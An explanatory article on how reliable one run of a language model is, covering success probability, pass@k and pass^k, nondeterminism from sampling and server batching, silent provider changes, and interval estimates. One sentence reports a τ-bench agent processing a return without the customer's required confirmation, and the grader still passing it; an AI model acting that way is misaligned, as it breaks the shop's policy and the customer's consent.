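# How reliable is a single run of a large language model? Variation between repeated runs on one task and what it means for deployment

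## What does it mean for a single run to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text and responds to text with text. People use these models for conversation and drafting, and also for problems that have a right answer, such as doing a calculation, writing code or changing a flight booking. A model may solve a problem on one run and get it wrong on another, even when the wording is identical. Someone who runs it only once therefore needs to know how much to trust the answer.

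Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for the largest bending moment in a floor beam and uses the answer to choose the beam. The beam is 6 metres long, rests freely on a support at each end and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre along its whole length. The textbook formula for this case, wL²/8, gives 45 kilonewton-metres. The model usually returns 45, but occasionally it applies the formula for a beam clamped at both ends, wL²/12, and returns 30. An engineer who gets 30 will choose a beam with two-thirds of the strength it needs, and the answer may show no sign of the mistake.

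This is unsupervised use, meaning that the output takes effect before any competent person or independent test has checked it. What matters to the engineer is the chance that this one answer to this one problem is correct. The model's score on thousands of other problems is of limited help. It also doesn't help that a second request would probably have come out right, because the engineer makes only one.

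### Prompts, runs and graders

The text given to the model, called the prompt, contains the user's question and any standing instructions the product's maker has put before it. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* Software splits the prompt into tokens, the model generates its reply as more tokens, and the software turns these back into words. The choice of each token is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is.

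A run is one complete, independent attempt at a task, started afresh from the same prompt. It is also called a "trial", "sample" or "attempt". If the engineer replies "are you sure?" in the same conversation, the model's next answer is not a second run, because the first answer has become part of the prompt.

For a chatbot, a run is a single reply to a question. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and its run is the whole chain of steps up to the final result. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the text the model receives at each step and controls when it continues. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and harness together.

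The grader is whatever marks a run as a success or a failure. For the beam, it could be an answer key that accepts 45 within one per cent. A set of tests could grade a program, and a teacher or a second language model with a marking scheme could grade an essay. A grader for an agent should check the outcome of the agent's actions. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

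The engineer in the example has no grader, and anyone who had the answer key would not need the model. People use graders in testing to learn in advance how often runs of a certain kind succeed.

### The success probability of a task

The quantity the engineer cares about is the success probability, written p: the chance that one run of a given model, in a given setup, solves a given task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it formally. Fix the agent's configuration and the grader. Let r(x, y) equal 1 if the output y solves task x, and 0 if it does not. Then

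p(x) = E[r(x, y)],

the average of r over all the outputs y that this configuration might produce for x, each weighted by how likely it is. For a given task this is a fixed number, though usually an unknown one. A bent coin is a fair comparison. The bend stays the same from toss to toss while the result varies, and the only practical way to learn about the bend is to toss the coin many times and count. The share of successes among the runs so far, the observed success rate, is an estimate of p.

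The value of p depends on the task, model, settings, harness and grader together, though people often attribute it to the model alone. Changing any of these can change p, and some changes are easy to miss because providers can serve the same model differently. One provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision than another, or cut off long prompts sooner. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, warns that the same underlying model can differ materially in capability between providers. It also recommends that evaluators report the reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate work a model does before it answers.

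The computer on which an agent works is also part of the setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a task that requires fitting a statistical model. Some language models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, which works if there is plenty of memory. With a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need no libraries. So a model's p on this task depends partly on a memory limit that may not be in the prompt.

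Graders can wrongly fail a run or wrongly pass one, so a value of p is only as meaningful as the rule that decides what counts as success. Anthropic reports that on a test problem about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the run as a failure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) concede that the grader in *τ-bench*, their set of simulated customer-service tasks, can pass a run in which the agent processed a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

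### Accuracy, agreement and robustness

Three other quantities regularly stand in for p, and each can be high while p on the task at hand is low.

The most common substitute is average accuracy, the share of correct answers over a whole set of tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three-quarters of its work, and with probability 0.8 on a task that makes up the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Relying on that average would make a user with the harder task too optimistic and a user with the easier task far too pessimistic. Average accuracy is also ambiguous. It can mean accuracy on the fixed list of questions in a test, which almost certainly doesn't include the engineer's beam, or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,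 from the US standards agency NIST, separates the two.

Agreement between runs is a different matter again. A model that applied the clamped-beam formula every time would return 30 on every run, with perfect agreement and p = 0. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical question answering, has a good name for this: "reliable incorrectness". (The consistency there is across several styles of prompt, but the point carries over to identical reruns.)

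A common measure, used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is estimated by the observed success rate. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. A task with p = 0.7 and a task with p = 0.3 both score 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from accuracy. This is also useful for debugging or auditing an agent, because a failure that recurs every time is easier to find. But an engineer cannot tell from the score alone whether to trust the result of a single run.

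Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when something about the task changes, most often its wording. The engineer might describe the beam as "simply supported" or as "resting on a support at each end", and the answer ought to be the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as average accuracy on the reworded prompts divided by average accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide changes on individual tasks, because new failures may be offset by new successes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore also count how often the answer to each question flips between right and wrong.

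The effect of rewording a task is easy to confuse with chance variation. Suppose p = 0.7 under both descriptions of the beam, so the wording makes no difference. If someone runs each version once, the probability that one result is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Telling whether such a disagreement comes from the wording or from chance requires repeated runs of each version.

Some of the literature uses "reliability" to cover all of this and more. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition from an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues include consistency and robustness, and add predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). These are sensible things to want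 from a product, but for a person who will act on one answer, the narrower sense comes first: a single run is reliable on a task to the extent that p is close to 1. How close it has to be depends on how serious a failure would be, but 0.7 is too low on any ordinary understanding of the word. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the same figure, stating that an agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time does not reliably succeed on it.

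### One run, several runs, every run

Research on repeated runs commonly uses three measures based on p. For a single task with independent runs, they have simple formulas, which are worked out here for p = 0.7 and k = 3.

| Measure | What has to happen | Formula | Value | Situation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One run succeeds | p | 0.70 | Typical use: ask once and act on the answer |
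| pass@k | At least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 0.973 | Retries, with a way to recognise a success |
| pass^k | All k runs succeed | pᵏ | 0.343 | Repeated use in which every failure counts |

One run fails with probability 0.3, so all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and at least one succeeds in the other 97.3% of cases. All three succeed with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. In the remaining 63% of cases, some runs succeed and others fail. The same model can therefore score 97% or 34% on the same task, depending on whether any or all of the runs must succeed. Readers can't interpret a pass rate unless they know which criterion was used and the number of runs, k.

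Pass@1 describes the engineer's situation. To benefit from pass@3, the engineer would have to run the problem three times and also know which of the answers 45, 30 and 45 to keep. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe pass@k as the result of taking the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the tests picks it.

In code generation, a set of tests can often serve as such an oracle. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs, and graded each program by running it against tests. A programmer with good tests can generate a hundred candidates and keep one that passes. Their paper made pass@k the standard measure for code generation, but they credit the slightly older idea to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019). In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues translated informal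 descriptions of programs into working code and counted how often a search found a program that passed its test cases within a fixed number of attempts.

Customer service has no such safeguard, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") in 2024. They introduced it with τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests to a shop or an airline from a customer played by a second language model. They argued that pass@k suits the discovery of a solution, whereas a company that answers the same kind of request repeatedly needs every conversation to end correctly. The simulated customer in τ-bench also phrases things differently from one run to the next, so its pass^k reflects a little of what the previous section called robustness as well as the agent's own variation. The idea has since appeared under other names, such as the "perfect stability rate" in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run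 Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026). This is the share of programming problems that a model solves on all five of five runs, which estimates pass^5.

Published scores are nearly always averages of these measures over many tasks. In that case, the formulas in the table apply to each task before averaging, not to the average. Suppose one agent solves seven of ten tasks every time and the other three never, while a second agent has p = 0.7 on all ten. Both have a pass@1 of 0.70. The first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 0.70, because repeating a task never changes its result. The second agent's pass@3 is 0.973 and its pass^3 is 0.343. The difference matters in practice because, as the Princeton researchers point out, people can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent only if it always fails on the same ones.

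## Why does the same prompt produce different answers?

An agent with p = 0.7 on a task gets the same prompt and setup on every run, so the difference between its successes and failures must arise during the run. Most of the variation arises because the serving software deliberately makes a random draw to choose each token. Some variation remains when the draw is switched off, because of rounding errors in the arithmetic. A company that hosts a model can also change it between runs without telling anyone, which may change p.

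### One draw per token

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the token drawn is one that marks the end of the reply.

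The conversion uses a formula called the softmax. In the form that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give, the probability of drawing token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between logits, so the leading token takes a larger share of the probability.

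Suppose the model working on the engineer's beam has got as far as "the largest bending moment is wL²/". The right continuation is 8. The clamped-beam formula needs 12, and the formula for a beam fixed to a wall at one end and free at the other needs 2. With made-up logits of 2, 1 and 0, and ignoring all other tokens, the softmax gives:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
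|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 9.0% | under 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is 2.7 times as likely to continue with 8 as with 12. At a temperature of 0.2, it is 148 times as likely, because dividing the logits by 0.2 raises the ratio to the fifth power.

Whichever token comes out becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. The probability of a whole output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for a prompt x is therefore a product,

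P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

and for a chatbot p is the sum of these products over all the outputs that the grader would accept. If the draw gives 12, the likely continuation is 10 × 36 / 12 = 30 kilonewton-metres, with correct arithmetic and correct units. A wrong token doesn't always mean a wrong answer, though, since a model that works at length sometimes goes back and corrects itself.

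Users can't always lower the temperature, because many reasoning models, which generate long intermediate work before they answer, don't let users set it. Those users get whatever randomness the provider has chosen.

### Temperature 0

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit. The same prompt should then give the same output every time.

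Atıl and colleagues ran eight common tasks ten times each on five models from 2024, using settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. They also compared the best and worst scores possible by picking answers from different runs, and found a gap of up to 70%. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) still cite that gap in *CoRun* as a reason to build more repeatable servers. The five models are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the variation probably came from the way servers run models, and ordinary servers still run them that way.

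The variation starts with how computers add numbers. They store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. It also reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

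To keep its chips busy, a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. Each logit is the result of a huge number of additions, and their order depends on the batch. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the sum a + b + c + d. If the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two processor cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it holds four requests, there are enough to give each core whole requests, and the software adds the numbers from left to right. Both orders are valid, but their results can differ in the last digits. So the logits for the engineer's prompt depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

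Researchers do not all agree on this explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the chip. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and rejects it. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives results that are identical to the last bit, and a server that received exactly the same batch twice would return the same outputs. The outputs vary because the batch varies, and users can neither see nor control the batch.

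The correction does not affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, because they varied batch size and hardware directly. They ran four small models at temperature 0 in twelve setups, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. For one of the models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the setups of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. The 9-point figure is partly due to the short test. AIME has 30 problems, and on a set of 500 easier ones the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

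Errors this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one reported example, the leading candidates in one setup were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another setup, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Taking the top token gives a different word in each setup.

### From one token to a different solution

Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference alone did not make any answer wrong.

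Once two outputs differ by one token, they soon differ in others. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 prompts through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a server busy with other requests. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most differed again almost immediately after it.

Longer outputs give two runs more chances to diverge. If the chance of diverging is 0.1% at each token, the runs stay identical through a 100-token answer 90% of the time, through a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and through a 10,000-token answer almost never. This fits Yuan and colleagues' findings for reasoning models, in which the two most likely tokens are also often close in probability. Across their twelve setups, the length of the 7B reasoning model's answers to an AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about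 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for an ordinary model of the same size.

When the model runs as an agent, its tools can widen the differences between runs. If one run begins by opening a file and another begins by running the tests, they get different results back, and those results become part of the text from which the model computes its next logits. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs on software-repair tasks often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Such an early difference can affect whether the run succeeds. On Anthropic's memory-limited task, where installing libraries first makes the run fail, a model that did so only some of the time would have a middling chance of success (p), even if it knew the statistics perfectly. The tools themselves can also vary between runs, for instance when a web search returns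 different pages or a command times out.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers can make inference (running a finished model) deterministic by having the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after some improvement.

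Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, had deterministic modes, but these are still slow. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second for eleven simultaneous requests in normal operation. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%.

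Both groups built faster alternatives to the usual deterministic mode. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a fixed order a few dozen at a time, and rolls back where the two versions differ. A server can apply it only to the requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 24% of tokens with one Qwen model and 45% with another of similar size that sends each token through only a few of its many components. They suspect that a rounding error can send a token to different components, after which the two computations are entirely different. Their own system, CoRun, pads every batch to one fixed size while it generates the reply, which made it 15% to 324% faster than the usual deterministic mode. CoRun suits busy servers but is slower than that mode with a single request and a lot of padding.

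The deterministic modes also fail in some cases. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server divides up a long prompt, and its reuse of stored results. With a small Llama model, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison. With a small Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every type. A mismatch in the last bit of a logit need not change any word of the answer. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on only one chip and is slower than the normal modes. None of these guarantees holds when the equipment changes, and Zhao and colleagues exclude different chips, number formats and software versions from theirs.

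### Repeatable and wrong

Deterministic inference also works above temperature 0. Software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so on a deterministic server the same seed and prompt give the same output. Fixing the seed doesn't make a model reliable, because it only repeats one of the model's possible answers, which may be right or wrong.

If a model succeeds with probability p = 0.7 on each of 100 tasks, and an operator gives each task its own fixed seed, then on average 70 tasks will succeed on every run and 30 will fail on every run. Pass^3 goes up because successes repeat, but an engineer who asks once still has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer.

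Temperature 0 replaces the random draw with the most likely token at each step, which can raise or lower p. Suppose a model can open its solution in three ways. One has probability 0.4 and leads to 30, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to the correct answer, 45. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the correct answer in 60% of runs. At temperature 0 the model always takes the first opening and returns 30, so p falls from 0.6 to 0. If that opening led to 45 and the others to 30, temperature 0 would raise p from 0.4 to 1. The user can't tell which case applies without checking the answer.

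Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would meet their definition of determinism. Deterministic systems offer reproducibility, which lets a developer replay a failure exactly to see whether a fix worked and lets an auditor rerun a decision. The engineer working on the beam gains little from this and loses a warning sign, because answers of 45, 30 and 45 reveal a problem that three identical answers of 30 would hide. Rewording the prompt can also still change the result. Writing "simply supported" instead of "resting on a support at each end" changes the logits, and the engineer may then get a different answer that is just as repeatable.

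### Changes behind a fixed model name

All of this assumes that the model and its setup stay the same, which people who use a model over the internet mostly can't check.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Those probabilities vary for the numerical reasons above, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied but would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no change. The method requires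 token probabilities, which were available from only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a newer method that needs only the output text. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0, because even a tiny change to the model then switches which one it outputs. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at 8. They traced one of these to the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The company had listed the switch in its public changelog, but a program that kept requesting the old model would have received the new model's answers.

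Some changes are accidental. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure faults in August and early September 2025 degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which run on three hardware platforms. At the peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The effect of batch size is compatible with that statement, because the changes in rounding are not meant to save money and do not particularly favour wrong answers.

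In spring 2026, answers from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changed because of the software around the model. Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug in how the agent stored earlier work, and added an instruction to be brief, which limited final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no harm in the instruction, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline, and the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

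A single user has much less evidence. If a prompt worked yesterday and fails today, the difference may be chance, as it may be when two wordings of a prompt give different results. To distinguish bad luck from a real drop in p, the user needs repeated runs from before the suspected change, and few users will have kept any.

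## How is a task's success probability estimated from repeated runs?

Suppose the engineer runs the beam problem ten times and gets the correct answer, 45, seven times and 30 three times. The observed success rate is 70%, but the true p could be different. A model with p = 0.5 gets seven or more right out of ten 17% of the time, and a model with p = 0.85 gets seven or fewer right 18% of the time. So ten runs can't reliably distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time.

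### The binomial model

Statisticians call an experiment with two outcomes and a fixed chance of success a Bernoulli trial. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a single run has mean p and variance

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent runs add up. The number of successes C in N runs therefore has variance Np(1 − p), and the observed success rate has variance

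Var(C/N) = p(1 − p)/N.

The standard error of the observed success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the task's true success probability and n is the number of independent runs. It measures how far the observed rate typically falls from p. With p = 0.7, it is 0.145 for ten runs and 0.046 for 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, the system stays the same and the grader is right, but each assumption can fail in practice.

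Runs are not independent when they share something that affects the result. If a provider stores its answer to a prompt and reuses it, ten runs give no more information than one. If a search tool breaks down for an hour, every agent run in that hour may fail. When the outcomes of any two of N runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated success probability is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. At ρ = 0.1, 50 runs give only as much information as eight or nine independent ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts its method to models that start every task in a new session, because an agent that remembers earlier tasks breaks the independence assumption.

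The system can also change during the test. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway through, the success rate will come out near 0.7, a value p never had. Even a model's name and version may not fully identify the system. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 simple questions about compass directions 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The mean scores were 83.3% and 84.0%. The gap is small, but one that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

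Grading errors matter most when p is high, because real failures are then rare. If a grader passes half of all wrong answers, a model with p = 0.98 has an apparent success rate of 99%. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Researchers can correct for it by measuring the grader's error rate on answers that people have checked. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues have worked out how to do this when an AI judge's verdicts are used to certify that a failure rate is below some limit.

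### Intervals for p

An interval gives a range of plausible values for p. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of experiments. The simplest method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the observed rate in place of the unknown p to calculate the standard error. This works because the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, a result known as the central limit theorem.

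The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it tests every candidate value of p with the standard error that this candidate implies. It keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. With p̂ = C/N and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) )] / (1 + z²/N).

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and contains the true value at least as often as its confidence level states. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about p before the test. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after C successes in N runs is a beta distribution with parameters C + 1 and N − C + 1, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% interval.

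| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 35–93% | 39–89% |
| 70 of 100 | 61–79% | 60–78% | 60–79% | 60–78% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |

With 100 runs and a moderate success rate, the choice of method for computing the confidence interval makes little difference. With ten runs, the normal approximation gives an upper limit above 100% when eight or nine succeed. When every run succeeds, the approximation's interval shrinks to a single point.

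Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often these intervals contain the true success probability. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed the intervals for each test. The same formula applies to repeated runs on one task. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data many times, also contained the true value too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every test size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which take a line or two of code.

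The figure of 92.5% is an average over all values of p, and it overstates how well the normal approximation works for reliable models. With p = 0.99 and 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that every run succeeds. The interval is then "100% to 100%" and misses the true value, so its coverage cannot exceed 63%. The expected number of failures matters more than the number of runs, and a few hundred runs can still be too few when p is close to 1.

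The Bayesian interval is easy to interpret because, given the prior, p lies inside it with probability 95%. Its drawback is that it depends on the prior, especially when the data contain no failures. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the uniform prior puts the chance that the next run fails at 1 in 52. The Jeffreys prior, which is also standard but gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, puts it at 1 in 102, about half as much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore compute the result for a whole set of plausible priors and report the range. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest that results from an older version of a model could serve as the prior for a newer one. That would save runs, but it assumes that the new version has not got worse at the task, which may be what the tester wants to find out.

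### When every run succeeds

It is easy to overrate a result in which every run succeeds. Substituting C/N = 1 for p in the usual variance formula, p(1 − p)/N, gives a standard error of zero, but only because this treats the estimate as the true probability. A model with p = 0.95 would succeed in all ten of its runs about 60% of the time.

A more useful question is how low p could be without making the result surprising. If p were below some value L, N successes in a row would have a probability of less than Lᴺ. Setting Lᴺ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound,

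L = 0.05^(1/N).

For 50 successes in 50 runs, L is 94.2%. The table's limit of 93% is slightly lower because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end. The engineer who sees 45 in all 50 runs can therefore conclude that the model fails on fewer than about 6% of runs. That rate may be good enough for a first draft, but it would be alarming if the failures were undersized beams.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed to show that p is above a target. This number is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

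| To show that p is above | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimum numbers, and a model that meets the target can easily fail the test. A model with p = 99.5% completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with p = 99.9% does so 74% of the time. To pass comfortably, a model needs a failure rate several times lower than the test can show.

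The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who restarts after each failure and reports only the final series without a failure will eventually get one from almost any model. With p = 0.98, a series of 50 runs has no failures 36% of the time, and at least one of three such series has no failures 74% of the time.

Asking a chatbot a short question 299 times costs little. An agent that takes an hour per run would need about twelve days of computing time for the same test, and a person may have to grade the results. Partly for this reason, claims of very high reliability on a particular task are seldom backed by direct measurement.

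### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If p is known, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Substituting the observed success rate C/N for an unknown p gives biased estimates of both.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. In the smallest example, with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true pass^2 is 0.25. The runs produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1. The average estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, which is 50% too high, because squaring raises the estimate more when the observed rate is above 0.5 than it lowers it when the rate is below 0.5. For the engineer's ten runs with p = 0.7, the true pass^3 is 0.343, but (C/N)³ averages 0.386. The same effect makes the corresponding shortcut for pass@3 too low, averaging 0.953 when the true value is 0.973.

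The unbiased estimators avoid this by counting groups of runs. Out of N runs there are (N choose k) ways to pick k different ones. The estimate of pass^k is the share of these groups in which every run succeeded, and the estimate of pass@k is the share in which at least one did:

pass^k ≈ (C choose k) / (N choose k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. If seven runs succeed, 35 of these groups contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimates are 35/120 = 0.292 for pass^3 and 119/120 = 0.992 for pass@3. Milletarì and Kundu explain that using C/N instead would amount to drawing the three runs with replacement, so one successful run could count two or three times.

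An unbiased estimate is right on average over many tests but can be far off in any one of them. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of both estimators. For pass^3 with p = 0.7 and ten runs, their formula gives a standard error of 0.22, which is large compared with the true value of 0.343. The estimate can also be misleading when k is close to N. For example, seven successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of exactly zero, although a model with p = 0.7 would succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

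For a single task, working from the interval for p is more informative. Because pᵏ rises with p, raising the interval's two ends to the power k gives a range for pᵏ. The Wilson interval of 40% to 89% becomes a range of 6% to 71% for pass^3, so ten runs give very little information about whether the model would get the beam right three times in a row.

### More attempts than runs

Neither estimator works when k is larger than N, since ten runs contain no group of twenty. Extrapolating to larger k for one task requires only the assumption that runs are independent with a fixed p, but the uncertainty grows quickly. After 50 successes in 50 runs, p could be as low as 94.2%, which would make the chance of 100 successes in a row 0.942¹⁰⁰, or 0.25%.

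An average over many tasks, with one run on each, can hide differences in p between tasks. If a model gets half of a huge set of questions right, p could be 0.5 on every question, or 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Pass@2 is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a second run on each question, because a single run on each gives 50% in both, however many questions there are.

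Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n runs per task, even infinitely many tasks determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. The average of pᵏ is pass^k, so five runs per task can determine pass^5 but generally not pass^10. By one of their bounds, with successes and failures exchanged, if pass^5 is 0.60, pass^10 can be anywhere from 0.36 (when all tasks are equally hard) to 0.60 (when each task always succeeds or always fails). The averages of p through p⁴ may narrow this range.

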